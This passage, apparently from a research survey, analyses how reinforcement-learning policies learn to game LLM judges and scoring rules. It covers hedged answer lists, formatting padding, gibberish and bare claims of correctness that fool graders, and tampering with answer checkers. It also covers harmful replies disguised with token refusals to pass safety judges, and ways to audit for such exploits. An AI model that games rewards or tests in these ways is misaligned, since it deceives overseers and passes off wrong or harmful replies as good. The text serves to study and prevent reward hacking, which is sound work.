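### A charge for each extra answer

One obvious correction is to let the first answer go free and deduct c for each further one. For a list of k answers,

reward = (1 if any answer is correct, otherwise 0) − c(k − 1)

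Adding the k-th candidate changes the expected reward by p<sub>k</sub> − c, so it raises the reward only if the candidate's probability exceeds the penalty c. With c = 0.10, the expected rewards of the four lists are 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. The best list has three answers, so the penalty removes only the candidate with a probability of 0.05.

A penalty above 0.5 always deters a second answer. The second candidate is no more likely to be right than the first, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the second's can't exceed 0.5. If several candidates can be right at once, p<sub>k</sub> becomes the probability that the new answer is right and all the earlier ones are wrong, and the limit of 0.5 still holds.

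The rule describes average reward, and GRPO complicates it slightly by rescaling rewards within each group. When every reply in a group contains the correct answer, the rewards differ only in their penalties, so even a tiny penalty can push the policy strongly towards shorter lists on questions that are easy for it.

The per-answer penalty also depends on counting answers correctly, which is hard when a reply puts alternatives in brackets or says "probably Jupiter, though some might say Saturn". A length penalty avoids the counting because it penalizes tokens, but it adds little penalty for a list of short names or a search query that packs in several guesses.

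### Three other scoring rules

A developer could instead divide the credit for a match by the number of answers, grade only one committed final answer, or combine precision and recall into an F1 score. Precision is the share of listed answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the reply lists, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If a question has only one correct answer, a list of k answers that includes it has an F1 of 2/(k + 1).

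The table gives the expected reward for the same four candidates.

| Scoring rule | 1 answer | 2 answers | 3 answers | 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any match | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Any match, minus 0.10 per extra answer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Credit divided by number of answers | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| One committed final answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Precision with recall (F1) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

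Dividing the credit makes the expected reward equal to the average probability of the listed answers, so adding a less likely candidate always lowers it. Under the commitment rule, the policy can mention any number of candidates, but only its final choice can earn credit.

Surprisingly, F1 rewards a second guess here. Adding a second answer raises the expected F1 whenever that answer is more than half as likely as the first, and 0.25 is more than half of 0.40. So F1 limits listing but doesn't remove the incentive to list.

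### When several answers are right

Everything above assumes that a question has one correct answer. The next table shows the reward when a question has two, for replies that give one or both of them, with a complete and an incomplete answer key.

| Scoring rule | Gives one, key has both | Gives both, key has both | Gives both, key has only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any match, minus 0.10 per extra answer | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
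| Credit divided by number of answers | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One committed final answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision with recall (F1) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

Only F1 rewards the complete reply more than the partial one. The charge and the division both penalise it, and the commitment rule gives it no credit unless the policy picks one of the two answers. If the division counted every correct answer, the complete reply would earn full credit when the key is complete, but the policy would still gain nothing by adding the second answer.

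Answer keys often omit valid answers. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for valid alternative answers to 49,938 training questions by sampling answers from five search models and having four other models check the evidence. They found alternatives for 19.0% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the alternatives. One question from another benchmark is what the primary male hormone is derived from. Cholesterol and androstenedione are both defensible answers, but the benchmark accepts only one, so a policy trained on such a key has to guess which answer the annotator wrote down.

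Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the expanded keys with this reward for a well-formed reply:

reward = 1 − α(1 − F1) if at least one answer is correct, otherwise 0.1

The weight α sets how much imprecision reduces the reward. At α = 0.2, any match receives at least 0.8, and the policy quickly learned to list many answers. At 0.8 it gave about one answer throughout training, and at 0.4 it settled on a moderate number. The arithmetic for the four candidates above shows a similar trend. With one correct answer, the best list has four entries at α = 0.2 and two at α = 0.8, while lists of three and four are almost tied at 0.4.

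On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, the policy trained at 0.4 reached an average F1 of 48.4, compared with 44.4 for one trained on the original single answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to handling ambiguity, but some of it may come from hedging. The policy gave more than one answer to 47% of MuSiQue's test questions, while a similar search found alternative answers for only 19.7%. That search probably missed some, but the gap is wide, and a second guess can raise F1 even when only one answer is right.

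Other question-answering experiments give conflicting results on which reward causes longer answers. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports switching from exact match to F1 because the exact-match reward led its policy to write very long answers that were more likely to include the correct one. Strict exact match gives no reward to a list of answers, so the matching may have been looser than the name suggests. In contrast, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that answers early in training were about 18% longer on average with F1 than with exact match, and that the exact-match policy ended up better on both measures. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), F1 produced longer responses and better results than either exact match or a rule that accepts any response containing the correct answer. Response length doesn't show how many answers a response gives, so these results don't settle how much listing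 each reward causes.

Answers can get longer without hedging. In one training run in *SanSi* (2026), the average answer grew from 2.6 words to 3.6, and the share containing the correct answer plus further words rose from 2.0% to 17.5%. A typical addition was the release year after a film title. The grader marked 95.6% of these longer answers correct, and it classed at most 0.7% of all answers as hedged under any of the rewards tested.

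### Emotion words and dialogue options

In two other experiments, the policy did learn to give several answers for reward.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of the person in a video clip without a fixed list of labels. To match words with similar meanings, such as "joyful" and "happy", their reward reduces each word to a base form, merges synonyms, and replaces each result with a core emotion from an emotion wheel, a chart that groups specific emotions under a few general ones. It then removes duplicates, computes F1, and averages the scores over five wheels.

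F1 normally penalizes extra guesses, but this procedure removes much of the penalty. An extra word doesn't lower precision if it falls into a group already on the list, and if it falls into a new group, it might match one of the annotators' labels. After training with GRPO, the model gave long answers full of redundant emotion words.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model gives more words (n) than the annotators did (m). The third column shows the factor when the annotators gave three words and the model gave six. The scores come from a separate test set.

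| Penalty | Factor when n > m | Three labels, six words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| Strict | 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| Proportional | m/n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Logarithmic | log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers, each lowering the score by less than one point. The strict one also caused what the paper calls reward degradation, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. Over three runs, those two averaged 68.05 and 68.00, effectively a tie. Ordinary supervised training on the same data scored 62.84, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained without the extra words. The score without a penalty may be inflated, since the test uses the same metric, which doesn't penalize redundant words.

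The logarithmic penalty, otherwise the most lenient, becomes the harshest when the annotators gave only one word. In that case log m is zero, so as the formula is written, a second word reduces the reward to zero.

The other experiment used a language model as the judge. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge of the same size compared each prediction with the line the human had written, and scored how similar the meaning was and how much of the information the prediction preserved. Among other tricks, the trained model learned to put several possible lines in parentheses. The paper doesn't explain why this raised the score, but a reply with several options is more likely to preserve the real line's content.

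The policy also wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns word for word, and asked needless questions. Gandhi and colleagues stopped some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but that introduced other hacks. When the policy could reason before answering, the judge's score rose to about 1.8 out of 2, while the average log-probability the policy gave to the real human lines fell from −3.56 to −10.2. In a blind comparison with those lines, people preferred the original model's replies 36.5% of the time and never preferred the judge-trained model's. The paper doesn't separate the effect of listing from that of the other tricks.

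All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. But that model was too expensive to use in training, so the experiment can't show whether a policy trained against it would have found other tricks.

### How question-answering graders treat lists and hedges

Benchmarks for factual questions faced this problem early, and their grading rules are more explicit than most. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, in which a model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply must contain the whole reference answer without contradicting it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so a reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk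 is incorrect, even if it says it is unsure about van Dijk.

The original grading prompt, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reuses, allows hedges and guesses as long as the reply includes the full answer and no incorrect information. Vague numbers get no credit. If the reference is 120,000 citations, "more than 50,000" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Otherwise, a reply could earn credit by giving a range wide enough to include thousands of possible answers.

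In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later revised how the grader treats lists. They had the original grader mark the same replies ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring causes of disagreement. Under the new prompt, a reply can mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader marks that one. A reply that doesn't commit counts as not attempted, so that listing guesses brings no benefit. An unhedged answer that includes a false item, such as a third daughter of Barack Obama, is still marked incorrect.

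The revised rule grades uncommitted lists the same as "I don't know", whereas the original graded them as incorrect. The effect of this change depends on the scoring. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. A single answer with probability q of being right then earns q − p(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q exceeds p/(1 + p). With p = 9, the policy should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. An uncommitted list that includes a wrong candidate would earn −9 under the original rule and 0 under the revised one. Neither rule makes listing better than admitting uncertainty.

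Both versions of the benchmark report a score that is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei and colleagues also warn that a model scoring below 50% can raise this score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

Epoch AI changed the prompt for its *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation instead of the grader. Since August 2026, it has told models in the prompt that wrong answers carry no penalty and asked for a single best guess. Models had previously declined 15% of questions on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82%. The average is now under 1%. Epoch AI now reports the plain share of correct answers, which makes sense when nearly every reply contains one guess. That metric would be a poor choice for training a policy to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

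Requiring a single answer doesn't stop a model from guessing before it answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct solutions to science problems that relied on guessing, enumeration or numerical search in place of the expected derivation. These made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model. Which solutions belong in this category is debatable. In one of their examples, a model found six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root, which seems a sensible way to find them.

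Ren and colleagues gave a model a set of hard mathematics problems, told it to avoid such shortcuts, and let it decline when it had no valid derivation. It declined 27.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. So letting the model decline removed mostly guesses, but also some sound answers.

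### Lists of harms, policies and interpretations

None of these studies used a safety judge, so applying their results to safety grading is inference.

Suppose a judge gives credit to a refusal that names the relevant harm, which for the bank-password request is fraud. A policy could learn to say that the request may involve fraud, malware, harassment or privacy violations, and to use the same sentence in every refusal. If the judge checks only whether the right harm appears, it is applying the any-match reward. The same would apply to a judge that looks for the right safety policy, or for a sign that the model considered an innocent interpretation. A rubric with several such criteria gives the policy several chances to gain from lists.

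Listing several answers should lower the reward when the judge looks for something bad. If the reward is 1 minus the probability of harm, each extra method or suggestion gives the judge another chance to find harm. The incentive to list therefore comes from criteria that reward a reply for containing something, and a developer can check a grading prompt for such criteria before training.

The corrections don't all transfer well. F1 and the penalties from *AffectGPT-RL* depend on a list of correct answers, which a safety dataset that labels replies only as safe or unsafe doesn't have. A deduction for each item needs no such list, but it can lead the policy to drop an important item. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is too much. They might be a parent checking a child's dose, someone who has taken two doses by mistake, or someone considering suicide. If the last of these has a probability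 of 0.05, a deduction of 0.10 teaches the policy to leave it out, although a sentence about where to get help could matter more than the rest of the reply. A developer could give each interpretation a value v for being addressed when it applies. The policy would then gain by including an interpretation whenever its probability p times v exceeds the deduction c. With v = 10, the sentence about help would be worth 0.5, well above the deduction of 0.10.

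The commitment rule from *SimpleQA Verified* looks more promising for grading reasons to refuse, because one harm usually matters most. A grading prompt could require the reply to say which harm applies to the request, and treat an unranked list of harms as naming none. The rule would work poorly for the paracetamol question, where a good reply may need to address two or three interpretations. The judge would then have to decide whether each one is useful to someone who might plausibly be asking.

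## How reinforcement learning finds padding that scores

A judge's bias toward padding affects training only once the policy writes padding. A few sampled replies may by chance contain an unneeded disclaimer, heading or refusal phrase. Such a pattern becomes common only if the policy produces it often enough, the judge accepts it, and the update reinforces it.

### From accident to habit

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the bank-password request. Seven comply, and one opens with a refusal phrase and then complies. If the judge marks the seven as unsafe and the padded one as safe, GRPO reinforces both the refusal phrase and the fraudulent email that follows it. The policy then writes the phrase slightly more often, which gives the judge more chances to reward it, and the pattern spreads faster.

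Training can reinforce a padding phrase only if the policy writes it and the judge misses it. If the judge catches the padded reply, all eight replies in the group score zero, and identical scores provide no training signal.

The judge's mistake must also be one that the policy can trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that the structure of the errors mattered more than their rate. They write ρ<sup>+</sup> for the false-positive rate, the share of bad replies that the judge accepts as good, and ρ<sup>−</sup> for the share of good replies that it rejects. If these errors strike at random, the average difference in reward between a good and a bad reply shrinks from 1 to

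J = 1 − ρ<sup>+</sup> − ρ<sup>−</sup>

With rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, so the policy mostly learns in the right direction but more slowly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy on programming problems with random errors in the reward in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. With error rates of up to 20%, the policy's average score stayed within one percentage point of the error-free run.

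Errors tied to a feature of the reply can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty grader. When the grader accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a sound grader. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

The same thing has happened with an ordinary language model as the judge. In a training run that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the correct answer in its prompt and still accepted them. (Further training on examples of such openers nearly eliminated these errors in smaller judges.)

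A judge's accuracy does not predict whether a policy will learn to exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to grade mathematics, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. At about step 450, a policy trained against the fine-tuned judge began to earn rewards for single characters and long stretches of gibberish. The original judge was less accurate and also failed many tests with such text, but a policy trained against it did not exploit these errors. Huang and colleagues suspected that this policy was too weak to do so.

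### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler account, in which testing the judge covers only half the problem because it leaves out how often the policy writes each pattern. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of replies per step, p is the policy's rate of producing the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

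The runs sampled eight replies to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 256 replies per step. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's replies were bare claims of authority, which assert that the answer is correct without giving it. That is about 5.5 replies per step, and the judge accepted 61% of them, so about 3.3 earned a reward. The judge accepted 90% of replies that gave an empty explanation of why the answer is correct, but the policy wrote these only 0.59% of the time, so only about 1.4 per step earned a reward. The policy exploited the claims of authority first, although someone testing the judge alone would have expected it to start with the empty explanations.

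Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the main experiment, exploitation began after a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times, so it should begin sooner for a pattern that is rewarded more often. A curve fitted to 12 runs puts the start at about step 281 / exposure<sup>1.03</sup>. For the claims of authority, this gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. Exploitation actually began at step 60.

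### Why hard prompts matter

Exposure counts rewards as if they were all worth the same, but under GRPO the value of a reward depends on the rest of the group. If a judge accepts a share q of eight replies and gives each a 1 or a 0, an accepted reply has the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The table shows the advantage for different numbers of accepted replies. The first value, 2.47, is lower than the 2.6 given earlier for the same case because Lyu and colleagues' formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.

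| Replies accepted, out of eight | Advantage of an accepted reply | Advantage of a rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

On a hard prompt, an accepted trick may be the only success in its group, which gives it an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 if six replies succeeded. The penalty for a rejected trick is also small on a hard prompt, but on an easy one it can be far larger than the gain from an accepted trick.

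Averaged over many attempts, a pattern's advantage is roughly proportional to (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)), where FPR is the pattern's false-positive rate and q is the rate at which the judge accepts the policy's typical reply. Training therefore favors the pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the typical reply. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the vulnerable judges initially accepted about 21% of replies on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%, the expression is 0.98 on the hard prompts and −0.06 on the easy ones, so training strongly favors the pattern on the hard prompts and slightly discourages it on the easy ones.

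Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The difference would remain in these versions, because an accepted reply would gain about 0.8 on the hard prompts and less than 0.4 on the easy ones.

### A test of the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 kinds of worthless reply, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. They measured each judge's false-positive rates by submitting a fixed example of each kind as the answer to 471 problems. They measured how often the policy produced such replies by sampling 4,000 replies from each starting policy on each set of prompts.

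The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies, which would keep the exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. The researchers therefore inserted the patterns into the policy's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting policies, so that every pattern appeared once at each dose and the dose did not depend on how favorably the judges graded the pattern.

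The experiment had 36 main runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no inserted patterns. The policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. Exploitation was counted as starting when the share of wrong replies of one kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

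This happened in 12 runs, all on hard prompts. The table shows how often the pattern that scored highest on each measure before training was the one the policy exploited first. The last column gives the probability that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance. That column uses only the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure | First pattern named, out of 12 runs | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
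|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate. The last column shows smaller differences because the false-positive rate alone already rules out the many patterns that a judge never accepts, though it is less useful for choosing among the rest. The controlled doses also made the policy's production rates independent of the judge's weaknesses. In ordinary training the two may rise together, and then the false-positive rate alone might work nearly as well.

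No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs. On easy prompts, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread either, as the advantage calculation would suggest. But the easy and hard prompts came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

The study by Lyu and colleagues also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. It trained the same starting policies on hard prompts against both the original judge and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and an empty opener on 61%, compared with 37%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in one run, the only one in which the original's highest exposure passed 1.92.

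In six additional runs, the researchers inserted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Predictions recorded before training were correct in all six runs about which pattern would be exploited first, and exploitation always began within the predicted range of steps.

Blocking one pattern did little to prevent exploitation. In four repeated runs, a rule rejected either the pattern that the policy had first exploited or the one with the highest false-positive rate. The policy still found a pattern to exploit in all four runs, and exposure predicted which one in three of them. In the two runs that blocked the pattern first exploited, the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

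Initial exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second replaced the first by step 300, although its initial exposure was below 1.5. An audit that checks only the most exposed pattern could therefore miss the one that dominates later.

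This evidence comes from one small policy and judges of mathematical correctness. The 12 runs with exploitation share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The patterns also replaced an answer instead of being added to one, as padding is. The same arithmetic should apply to a disclaimer added to a harmful reply, but nobody has tested exposure with a safety judge.

### Where the first examples come from

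Fine-tuning data can unintentionally supply a model's first examples of cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by changing the program that checked the answer. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. Two of these models later cheated in 80% to 90% of their attempts at the peak of training, though Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated. In a separate test, three smaller models began cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples cheated.

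Reinforcement learning probably finds padding more easily than it finds test tampering. A developer who screens fine-tuning data for cheating would have little reason to remove a polite disclaimer. Safety-trained models also often use refusal phrases and warnings, so a policy may start out producing them far more often than stray symbols.

Another advantage of padding over gibberish is that it can accompany a good answer. A disclaimer that often appears in good replies can therefore spread even before the judge's bias makes any difference. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a known bonus for one harmless feature at a time to a rubric judge's score, and compared the odds of the feature in good and bad replies during the first 60 steps. On health questions,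 self-praise was less common in good replies than in bad ones (odds ratio 0.57), and the policy began to exploit it at step 460. Blessings were about equally common in both (odds ratio 1.02), and the policy began to exploit them at step 68.

In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus during training. They suspect the feature was too rare in those settings for the policy to discover, which would fit the idea of exposure. The six settings where it did exploit the bonus are too few to separate the effect of co-occurrence from differences in how common each feature was or how easy it was to write.

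### Jinyan Su's accidental case

Reinforcement learning has also produced padding that nobody planted. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures, for a project on teaching models when to abstain. In 12 of the runs, GPT-4o provided part or all of the reward by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts.

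In one run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA and stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps. Its score on SimpleQA, which was not part of its training, then climbed from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. GPT-4o graded this test as well.

Su checked the final model on a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the replies correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak in the training curve.) Before training, the judge had accepted 5.3% and 8.0% had contained the answer, so training had apparently taught the model no facts. Matching words can miss a correct paraphrase, but paraphrases are unlikely to explain the gap between 31.3% and 6.7%. On HotpotQA itself, the judge accepted 50.7% of the replies and 16.0% contained the answer.

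The replies had become longer and more elaborate. On HotpotQA, 59% had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of supposed background, compared with at most 13%. Su regraded the same replies five times, and the SimpleQA score stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%. As with the added text in Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge's mistake was consistent, so a majority vote would not remove it.

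To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and structure to replies from several models without changing their answers, then graded the replies again. A second version of the test used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge marked correct.

| Policy and test questions | Original replies | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
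|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised every score for the untrained model and the model trained with mixed rewards. For the model that had exploited the judge, three of the four scores fell. Su concludes that this model had already found the style the judge preferred, so any change could only hurt. The exception, a 10-point rise on SimpleQA, doesn't fit that explanation.

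As in *Know Thy Judge*, the rewriting may also have changed the content. A strong model could correct a wrong answer, and Su does not report checking whether the rewritten replies contained the reference answers. The trained policy also often fabricated its background sections, which added false claims as well as structure. The results show that this judge accepts many wrong answers in this style, but they don't separate the effects of headings, length and invented context. Removing each element in turn from the trained policy's replies would have been more informative.

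Su then replaced the grader. The original used the long SimpleQA prompt, with worked examples and detailed rules. The new one uses a five-line prompt to judge only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and it can output only "correct" or "incorrect". Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again.

This doesn't show that the shorter prompt stopped the exploitation. At the same time, Su lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0, cut the output limit from 10 tokens to 4, and removed the option to mark a question as not attempted. The later runs also used other models, data and prompts. Above all, exploitation was rare under the old grader, occurring in one of 12 runs. If each new run had the same one-in-12 chance, 20 runs in a row would still be free of exploitation about 18% of the time.

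A fair comparison would repeat the Qwen3-4B run several times under each prompt, with the same temperature and output limit, and check the replies against the reference answers. Giving the saved replies to the new grader first would take much less compute. If the grader still accepted many wrong replies, the later runs may have been lucky.

### Auditing a safety judge before training

For a safety audit based on exposure, a developer would need to sample the starting policy on the training prompts and count how often harmful replies come with each kind of padding, such as a refusal phrase or a claim of educational purpose. This count should exclude ordinary disclaimers on harmless replies. The developer would then measure how often the judge accepts the padded harmful replies.

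The second measurement needs to include harmful replies that the judge would have accepted anyway, which the flip rate leaves out. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini missed nine of the 300 harmful replies without added text and still accepted about seven of these with the token refusal. Adding the 58 verdicts that flipped gives a false-positive rate of about 65 in 300, or 22%, slightly above the flip rate of 19.9%.

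Lee and colleagues' training runs use a realistic 256 replies per step, and 40% of their prompts are harmful, so about 102 of the replies are relevant. If a policy opened 2% of these with a token refusal and then complied, GPT-4o-mini would reward about 0.45 of them per step. The rate of such replies would have to reach about 9% for this exposure to pass 1.92. That threshold comes from mathematics runs of 300 steps, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a safety limit, especially in a longer run.

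A safety judge also differs from a mathematics judge in that the policy usually has an honest way to earn the reward. It may be unable to solve a hard problem, but it can nearly always refuse a harmful request, and most judges accept a plain refusal. If six of eight replies to a prompt refuse, a padded harmful reply gains little if the judge accepts it and loses a lot if the judge rejects it. Padding should help most on prompts where the policy almost always complies, such as disguised requests that get past its earlier safety training. It may also help when another part of the reward penalises plain refusals. An average over all prompts would hide both cases, so the audit should report exposure separately for prompts on which few replies earn a reward.

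The sample must be fairly large. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 replies, its rate is probably below 0.075%, which in Lyu and colleagues' setting put its exposure at no more than 0.19. The research group EleutherAI estimates the rates of rarer exploits by using text that makes the exploits more likely, then correcting for the text's effect. Early in training, however, this method underestimates the rates by orders of magnitude. After changing the judge or blocking a pattern, a developer needs to repeat both measurements, because the next most exposed pattern may have nearly as much exposure.

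An audit of this kind covers only the patterns someone thought to list. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies against judges that had no reference answer, as is usual in safety grading. The policies learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes. One accepted solution was right until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and about 47% later on. Wang also tried to use measurements taken before training to predict exploitation of three new judges, but the result was inconclusive.

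Lee and colleagues' checks of Jev before training point to the same gap. Adding sentences that claimed a harmful reply was safe rarely changed Jev's verdict, so an audit of such padding would have found little vulnerability. Yet in a human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and did not confidently fail any harmless ones. When the researchers turned Jev's probabilities into a yes-or-no reward, the share of replies to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed rose during both training runs.

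## Rubrics that reward what a reply includes

A judge that applies a rubric without error can still reward padding. If a criterion requires a referral to a doctor and the reply contains one, the judge is right to give credit, even when the rest of the reply is wrong.

### The rubric reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form of the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a version that allows negative criteria, which describe things a reply should avoid:

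R = (Σ<sub>pos</sub> w<sub>k</sub>g<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>neg</sub> |w<sub>k</sub>|(1 − g<sub>k</sub>)) / Σ<sub>all</sub> |w<sub>k</sub>|

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion k, and g<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the reply and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights and the second covers those with negative weights, so R lies between 0 and 1.

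Suppose a user has burned their hand on a pan. One reply tells them to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. Another tells them to rub butter on it, which is wrong, then adds a disclaimer, a referral and two signs of a serious burn. The table shows the points each reply earns under a small invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct reply | Padded, wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
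| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists two signs of a serious burn | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says that it does not replace medical advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Reward** | | **12/20 = 0.60** | **15/20 = 0.75** |

The judge's verdicts are all correct, but the padded reply still wins despite its wrong advice. It earns five points for not recommending ice. If the negative criterion also mentioned butter, the padded reply would score 0.50 and lose, but the rubric's author would have to anticipate toothpaste and every other bad remedy as well.

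HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, subtracts negative points and divides by the positive total, which gives 0.47 and 0.67. For any one prompt, the two versions are linear functions of each other, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from both unless the scores were clipped.

A presence criterion gives credit when a reply contains something, while an absence criterion gives credit when a reply is free of errors or unwanted content. The sign of a criterion's weight doesn't determine its type. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data were positive, even for absence criteria such as one against fabricating eligibility rules.

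### Judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate two problems. The judge may give credit for a criterion the reply doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the reply gets worse in ways no criterion covers. They studied general quality in medicine and science, not refusals or harmful requests, so most of the results apply to safety grading only by inference.

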